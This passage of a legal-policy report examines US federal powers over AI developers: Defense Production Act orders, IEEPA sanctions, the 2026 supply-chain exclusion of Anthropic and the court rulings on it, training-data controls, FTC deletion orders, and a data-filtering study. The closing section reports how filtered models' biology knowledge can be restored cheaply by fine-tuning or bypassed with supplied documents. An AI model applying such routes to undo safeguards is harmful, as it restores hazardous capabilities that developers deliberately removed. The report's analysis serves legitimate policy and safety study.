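The more likely demand was for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale, since the weights and capabilities would stay the same. Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. This matters because Commerce's rules let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. They also let it reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, which would seem to help Anthropic even if the product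 is the same. But Rozenshtein notes that both rules apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so the executive branch could remove that protection.

Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the 2024 survey of existing AI powers, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight advantage because the allocation power is broadly worded. Its reference to conditions seems to suit a dispute about terms, though the government would have to explain why it was allocating a service that wasn't obviously in short supply.

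The most extreme demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself, which would mean asking for a new product. Federal emergency agencies have maintained that they can make companies accept contracts for things the companies don't ordinarily produce. Baker replies that if Congress had intended this, it should have said so clearly. The government does have one textual argument, which is that retraining might qualify as a service because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

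Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not granted that power. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers, while the Defense Production Act expressly authorises some compulsion. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a developer's choices in training a model are protected speech.

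If courts allowed compelled retraining, a later administration might use it to demand *more* safety, perhaps by ordering a version of a model without virology knowledge. But the order would only give the government a safer copy, and would not stop the developer from selling the original to everyone else.

Bullock thinks Anthropic would most likely have responded to a formal order by complying under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately seeking a temporary restraining order. Anthropic refused the terms, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, and no order under the Act appears to have followed. Rozenshtein points out that the two measures fit together awkwardly, since the designation treats the company's technology as a danger to the armed forces, while an order under the Act would treat it as something they can't do without.

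### Whether the Act can impose safety rules

In May 2026 the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, and Ball and Frazier examined whether the Act could support it. They concluded that an order to hand over a model for vetting does not fit Title I's purchasing powers, Title III's subsidies or Title VII's power to gather information. They quote Ashley Mehra, who says the Act was originally meant to "compel private industry to produce strategically necessary resources" in an emergency. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher also object that the Act exists to secure supplies, not to impose safety rules.

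The Act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity", as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has repeatedly amended the Act, including to broaden this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. A model that can break into a power company's network is obviously relevant to protecting critical infrastructure. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could tie the vetting of a model to a "specific, ongoing national defense effort", but the definition doesn't require such an effort.

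However, a broad definition only widens the purposes for which the president may use the Act's powers, without adding new powers. Protecting the electricity grid can justify putting a government order first or allocating scarce transformers, but it doesn't give the president the power to license them. The critics therefore seem right about mandatory vetting, even if they understate how much the Act covers. The allocation power remains the government's best argument for an outright restriction, but officials would have to persuade a court that Congress handed over control of AI development in a clause about distributing supplies. The major questions doctrine makes courts skeptical of such claims.

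Presidents of both parties have already interpreted the Act very broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the Act has become a general tool for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That history gives only limited support for using the Act to restrict AI. A developer ordered to withdraw its main product would have good reason to sue, and courts get few chances to decide how far the definition extends because companies that receive subsidies have no reason to challenge it.

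### Displacing a training run with government orders

The government might instead interrupt a training run by ordering use of the chips it runs on, without mentioning the model. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company for 90 days. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 40,000 of them for 30 days. The cloud company can't refuse just because it has already rented them out. If the run can continue on the remaining 60,000, it loses 1.2 million of its planned 9 million chip-days and finishes about 12 days late. The developer probably couldn't recover damages from the cloud company, because the Act shields companies from liability for complying with an order.

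A twelve-day delay might matter if officials need time to finish a safety test. To stop the run altogether, the government would have to take and keep all 100,000 chips, which would cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. The developer could meanwhile continue from its last saved copy on another company's chips, so officials might have to occupy several clusters at once.

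Commerce's rules also limit this approach, because they forbid agencies to use rated orders to obtain more of something than they need, or to obtain it earlier than they need it. If officials ordered chips only to keep them from a developer, the order would break those rules, and an internal email revealing that motive would be very damaging in court. The government would have a much stronger legal case if it had a use for the chips. During a wave of cyberattacks, for example, it might need enormous computing capacity to search the software of hospitals and power companies for vulnerabilities. It could then lawfully displace a private training run, but it couldn't choose when to do so, or whose run to displace, based on concern about one model.

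A training run in a developer's own data centre is harder to displace. If the developer doesn't rent out computing power, it can object that the government is ordering a service it doesn't perform. Commerce could override that objection or issue an allocation order for the facility, but the allocation order would raise the same doubts as any other. No administration appears to have tried to displace a training run by either method.

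### Renewal until December 11, 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods. Congress let the main powers lapse in October and November 2025, then extended them to January 30 and later to September 30, 2026. President Trump signed the next extension on September 2 as part of a stopgap spending law, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 and changes nothing else in the Act.

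The DPA Modernization Act, a five-year renewal that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would change much more. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents could use the priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would rule out a threat like Hegseth's unless the president had first declared a relevant emergency, though presidents can declare national emergencies fairly easily. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and create a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defence. None of its main changes would create a power to license models.

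The bill had no Senate companion in mid-August. The House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment in June that renumbers the Act's titles as the bill does, and seems to be an attempt to pass the renewal as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Unless Congress extends the Act by December 11, the government will lose its powers to issue new priority and allocation orders and to demand information. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on liability for obeying past orders have no expiry date.

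## Emergency economic powers and supply-chain exclusions

The Defense Production Act deals with American industry, whereas Congress wrote the emergency economic powers and the supply-chain laws mainly to address foreign threats. Officials who want to use those powers and laws against an American developer therefore usually have to find a foreign element. For some purposes, a foreign customer is enough. Since September 2026, one court has read one of the supply-chain laws as requiring no foreign element.

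### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most of the resulting programmes, often by listing people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

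Declaring the emergency is easy. Courts almost never question a declaration, and presidents renew old ones every year. Describing a danger from an American model as foreign is harder. If officials fear that an American customer will use an American company's model to make a pathogen, no part of the threat comes from abroad. The Act fits much better if they fear that Chinese military hackers will use the model, and the president could probably rely on the emergency over foreign hacking declared in 2015.

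Being an American company is not a complete defence. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, because the charity held its money for the benefit of people abroad. An AI developer differs from the charity because it owns its weights and uses them for its own profit, and a foreign customer has an interest only in their own subscription.

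That subscription is still enough for some orders. The president could forbid American developers to serve listed hackers, or everyone in a particular country. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 export order points out that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But an order against every foreign user, like the June 2026 one, would be hard to connect to any particular emergency. It would also leave Americans free to use the model, unless the developer again shut it down for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

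Foreign investment in an American developer gives the president only limited power over the developer itself. He could freeze a foreign fund's shares or forbid the fund to buy more. But a shareholder doesn't own the company's property, and the Treasury normally treats a company as frozen only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. Freezing a 3% stake might make it harder for the developer to raise money, but it wouldn't let officials decide which models the developer releases.

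Foreign-made models are the easiest case, since both the company and the alleged threat are abroad. The president could forbid Americans to pay a Chinese developer for access to its hosted model. Stopping Americans from downloading a free copy of the model's weights would be much harder, because of an exemption that Congress added in 1988.

### The exemption for information

The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Its examples include publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds, and Congress broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The exemption does not cover some information controlled for export on security grounds.

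In 2020, judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act's exemption for informational materials. The administration said it was regulating business transactions, but the judges said the restrictions would have stopped users from exchanging videos and other protected material.

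A chatbot's answer is information in any ordinary sense. Legion LegalTech argued this in its lawsuit over the June order, and the Harvard Law Review essay considers it arguable for both Fable and its outputs. The Treasury could reply that its regulations exempt only materials already complete at the time of the transaction, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer has paid. This is a real problem for developers, although in 2024 courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of a statute just because the wording is unclear.

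Published weights avoid that problem because they are already complete. The government would have to argue that weights are more like a machine than a book, because people run them rather than read them. That argument has some support in the Treasury's rules on Iran, which don't exempt exports of software subject to the export control regulations. But those rules concern exports, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. Sanctions on a Chinese laboratory might therefore cut off its American revenue while its open models stayed legal to download.

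### Executive Order 13873

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to deal with foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. The order lets the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments, forbid a transaction in information or communications technology if the transaction poses an unacceptable risk and a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied the technology. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. In June 2024 Commerce used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

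Commerce could probably take similar action against a hosted Chinese model. It might also forbid an American company from building a product on Chinese weights. The Berman Amendment limits the order, however, as it limits other actions under IEEPA. The TikTok restrictions relied on the emergency that this order declared.

The order is a poor way to control a model that an American company made. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the order was meant to address imports, while the government was concerned about Fable's use abroad. It concludes that IEEPA would have given the June directive an even weaker basis than export law did.

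### The ruling on tariffs

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The president had relied on his power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this did not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine and rejected the argument that emergency laws are exempt from it. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

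The ruling doesn't affect ordinary sanctions, since the Act expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions. An order to stop serving a group of foreign hackers should therefore remain lawful. A general licensing system for American models would be much harder to defend, because six justices have now refused to read one word in the Act as authorising a programme of that size. The president would have to show that the words "regulate" and "any interest" authorise the system, and explain why a developer's few foreign customers or shareholders gave him control over its whole business.

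### Closing communications facilities

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities inside the United States. President Roosevelt used it after the attack on Pearl Harbor to put radio stations under government control. Most lawyers who have considered applying it to AI reject the idea because of the section's wording.

Section 606(c) applies during a war, a threat of war or another national emergency that the president proclaims. It covers radio stations and some devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", but the president can close such a device only if it is suitable for use as a navigational aid more than five miles away. The faint radio waves that computer chips emit would not be enough to bring a data centre under this power. Congress added the provision in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would follow American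 signals to their targets.

Section 606(d) covers facilities for wire communication, which might include the cables that connect a hosted model to its users. It requires an actual or threatened war, so a general emergency over AI isn't enough. Closing the cables would also disconnect everyone else who relied on them. A training run isn't a communications service, even though its chips exchange data over cables. In a war, a president could claim these powers and act before the courts ruled, but no president has used them to control the internet or an AI model.

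### Two supply-chain laws

The government has more discretion over what it buys. Two statutes let it exclude a technology supplier as a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026. The statutes differ in whose conduct counts as a risk, what warning the supplier gets and which court hears its challenge, but they are similar enough that news reports often treat them as one.

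| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense | Head of any federal agency |
| Whose conduct is the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the government can protect | National security systems | Agencies' information technology more generally |
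| Required notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, before the decision unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in northern California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (September 25, 2026) |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. For section 3252, Pentagon rules also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence.

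Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under it, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the case. Section 3252 has a clause barring court review, but a Lawfare article argued that the clause may protect only a decision to withhold information, and that even if it covers more, it can't protect an action that goes beyond the statute.

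### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform and asked for permission to put it to "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

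Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in mass surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At the February 24 meeting where Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, he also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it didn't accept his terms by 5 p.m. on February 27.

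Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In his own post soon after, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and forbade any company that did business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

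Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, finished a four-page risk memorandum on March 2. Hegseth made the formal determination under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the section 3252 designation along with the president's and Hegseth's orders. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude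 under section 4713 while the section 3252 designation was suspended.

### The ruling in California

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. Much of the evidence came from Michael's memorandum, which attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions had been in the Pentagon's contracts for two years, during which officials had praised Claude and raised no supply-chain concerns.

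The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin thought the government's own filings undermined this claim. The Pentagon had told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed, so signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger.

She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation. This mattered because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, was wrong. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't see how it is used, change it or switch it off. Any update requires installing a new version, which the Pentagon tests first. The government stopped defending the memorandum's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation.

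Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, while Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence under secretary, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

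Lin held that Anthropic hadn't shown that the president lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using Claude. Carrying out the order was still unlawful, however, because it was retaliatory. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation had left officials unsure whether it would work as they needed.

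The majority read the statute's verbs as not requiring bad intent, so Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

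The two statutes' wording explains part of the disagreement between the courts. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs in section 4713. Still, Henderson's reading seems better, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and almost every software licence restricts use in some way. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative history also contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions.

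The majority's evidence was also weaker than its summary suggests. Lin's order describes a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. These incidents show that a supplier's choices can affect what the government gets from a model, but they are very weak evidence of sabotage.

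The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's best argument, that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a military risk even if it means no harm. But the Pentagon can meet that concern by buying another model, and it's less clear why it also needs to exclude the supplier from its contractors' work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May. The government conceded in California that this is equally true of the models made by Anthropic's competitors.

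The two courts disagree more directly on the Constitution, and neither can overrule the other. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that prompt notice afterwards was enough. Lin had found that the Pentagon acted because of the company's public criticism, and that nothing justified acting without advance notice.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court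 reversed earlier rulings in the executive's favor. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force.

### What a designation does to a model

A designation removes a model from government systems and from contractors' work for the government. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. Section 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and refuse subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

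Everyone outside the defence industry can keep using the model. The Justice Department acknowledged that, under section 3252, even defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. They could also use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

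The commercial damage can extend beyond the business that an order legally covers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including Hegseth's unauthorised ban, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin's injunction prevented most of that loss. A developer that depended on federal contracts might give in to such a threat long before a court could intervene.

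But even a lawful designation doesn't stop a developer from training models, hosting them or publishing their weights. In April 2026, a month after the designations, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and began giving it to selected partners. News reports soon described the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, as a Mythos user.

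## Restricting or deleting training data

A supply-chain designation limits who buys a finished model but does not change what the model has learned. To stop a model from learning something dangerous, officials would have to keep the data from the developer or make the developer remove it before training. Outside the nuclear field, no federal statute appears to let them do either just because a dataset is dangerous. The closest laws depend on where the data came from, how the company got it or who will receive it.

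### Leaked classified documents

The Espionage Act of 1917 protects "information relating to the national defense". Like nuclear documents, some of this information could leak and end up in a training set. In 2023, for example, an Air National Guardsman posted Pentagon documents in an online chat group, and other users copied them to social media.

Holding such a document by accident isn't a crime. Section 793(e) of the Act applies to a person without authorisation who wilfully passes on a defence document or wilfully keeps it instead of returning it to the government, and the maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Prosecutors have a much stronger case if officials tell a developer that a particular file is in its training set and the developer then keeps it or sends it to a contractor. Most developers would presumably delete the file.

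The Espionage Act is less useful against a model that has already learned from the file. Prosecutors could argue that a model's weights contain defence information if the model has memorised a secret document, but this argument raises the same difficulties as it does with nuclear secrets. The Act also has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's section on injunctions, and it doesn't reach most collections of public facts. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aviation industry for Germany, because he had used sources that anyone could lawfully consult. A model that assembles a military secret from public sources is in a similar position.

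### Weapons data and export rules

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict "technical data" about weapons and other military items, regardless of file format. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a training set may qualify if it reflects the performance of a listed weapon or includes simulations of controlled missions.

Training a model on this data is probably not a violation in itself. The law firm Shumaker explains that the regulations control the release of technical data to a foreign person. If an American company trains a model on its own computers and only Americans can see the data, no foreign person has received it. But the company needs permission if a foreign engineer can open the files. Buchalter (2026), another law firm, says the same can apply to "certain AI model training parameters".

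Training abroad is riskier. Under the regulations, sending technical data overseas isn't an export if the data stays encrypted until an authorised recipient opens it. But a model can't ordinarily be trained on encrypted text, and once someone decrypts the data in a foreign data centre, local staff there may be able to see it.

The finished model can also release controlled information through its answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert on the arms regulations. Asked only straightforward questions, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon. The researchers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

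Removing controlled documents from the training set might not prevent this, because a model can combine public facts into something that no single source contained. Not everything on the open web is exempt, either, because the arms regulations exempt only information released through certain channels, such as bookstores and libraries. The civilian exclusion for published material is broader. Neither agency has issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs, according to Just Security.

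### Bulk personal data

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It covers genetic, biometric, location, health and financial data, along with identifiers such as account numbers. For health data, a large amount means data on more than 10,000 people. The rule is based on emergency economic powers.

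An American developer can still train on such data in the United States. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) says the rule generally doesn't address how Americans collect or use data within the country. The rule also doesn't stop an American company from receiving data from a Chinese one. But sending data to a Chinese subsidiary for development work can break the rule. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives the example of a company that sends bulk financial data to a research subsidiary for the subsidiary to build a software tool.

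The rule also treats access to a model as access to its training data in some circumstances. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the American subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, and the chatbot can repeat that data when asked. Selling subscriptions to the parent company is prohibited if the subsidiary knew or should have known that the chatbot could do this, even though the licence doesn't mention the data.

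This theory is more careful than the one behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic because it depends on what a particular model can reveal. The developer can solve the problem by refusing the foreign customer or by preventing the model from repeating the data. The theory is harder to apply to free open-weight models, since the rule covers sales, licences and similar commercial deals. The rule also exempts informational materials. Its purpose is to protect Americans' privacy from foreign governments, so it doesn't help an official who fears a model will learn to design a virus.

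### Data about pathogens

The law mostly controls pathogens themselves rather than data about them. Laboratories must register with the government before they can hold certain dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, but this requirement doesn't cover a file containing a virus's genome. Many such genomes have been in public databases for years. Export controls cover some unpublished technology for producing listed pathogens.

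Recent policies have done little to change this. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, proposed new biosafety rules. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists disease-causing agents, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins and prions, but not data about them. The rules would bind only institutions that NIH supports. A separate new policy on research with dangerous pathogens is also limited to federally funded work, and some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* makes a similar complaint about the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Conditions on federal grants don't bind a private AI developer that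 takes no federal money.

### Proposals to grade biological data

In 2025, scientists met for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed controls on data that could help AI contribute to biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) developed the idea into five "Biosecurity Data Levels".

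| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
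| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment and take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they could not take out its raw weights, so the proposal would restrict some models as well as data.

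Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) may overstate the 100 researchers' support for the framework's details by reporting that they had endorsed it. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, call what the researchers endorsed an "entreaty" to prevent misuse, and the five levels were a later attempt to design the controls.

The restrictions would affect an estimated 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's authors. The figure is rough because the authors haven't yet specified which virus families and quantities of data belong at each level. They want the rules to apply only to newly created data, because trying to recall data that is already public would be hopeless.

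None of this has legal force. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind all scientists, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. If Congress is slow, they suggest that NIH write the first version of the rules, though NIH could probably bind only the institutions it funds. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, also makes recommendations on governing biological data and includes an appendix of legislative proposals.

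Delay is the most obvious drawback. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, examines how the framework would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption seems sensible, but the board would need a way to lift restrictions within hours, because scientists need data most urgently before anyone knows how significant an outbreak is.

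### Orders to delete data and models

The government's only established way of making companies destroy models because of their training data is the Federal Trade Commission's deletion settlements, which are unrelated to national security.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about when facial recognition was switched on and had broken its promise to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed from them. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

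The FTC had usually been more lenient. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) notes that in an earlier case over children's data, the FTC let Google and YouTube keep what they had built with that data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the tougher approach to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users.

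The second case involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its health app Kurbo, which it marketed to children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The resulting order again required the company to delete algorithms as well as data, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022).

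In both cases the company had allegedly obtained or kept the data unlawfully, and the FTC wanted to stop it from profiting. That reasoning doesn't apply to data that is dangerous but lawfully obtained. A developer that downloads virus genomes from a public database hasn't deceived anyone and doesn't need anyone's consent. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, but it must show that the practice causes consumers substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The possibility that a stranger will misuse a model doesn't fit that test well.

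These cases were also settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could order deletion over a company's objections. Everalbum agreed to delete a facial recognition system built from its users' photographs, but a developer told to delete a general-purpose model worth billions of dollars because of a tiny part of its training data would almost certainly go to court.

Deletion can also come long after a company obtains the data. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photographs it received from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, and the facial recognition models trained on them, according to Tech and Business' *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement*. The FTC may now use the remedy less often. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark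 Meador as saying that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures".

### Whether removing data removes the ability

Legal control over training data is useful only if withholding the data makes a model less dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main public test of this in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model used all the data; for others, the team first removed documents related to dangerous biology.

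The filter looked for suspicious terms, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed the documents containing them. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Even with the AI reviewer, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so the extra computation is not a good reason for a developer to refuse.

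The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

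Filtering was also difficult to undo. The team tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which any user can retrain.

The protection has large gaps. A filtered model can still use an answer in a document it is given, so a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, but a good model can also explain and combine what it finds. An additional safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The models tested were also small, and answering test questions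 is very different from helping someone make a weapon.

The other gap is cost, since ten thousand steps of fine-tuning may be inexpensive. A later team put the computing bill for reversing the filter at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be the greater obstacle, because the test and dataset they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

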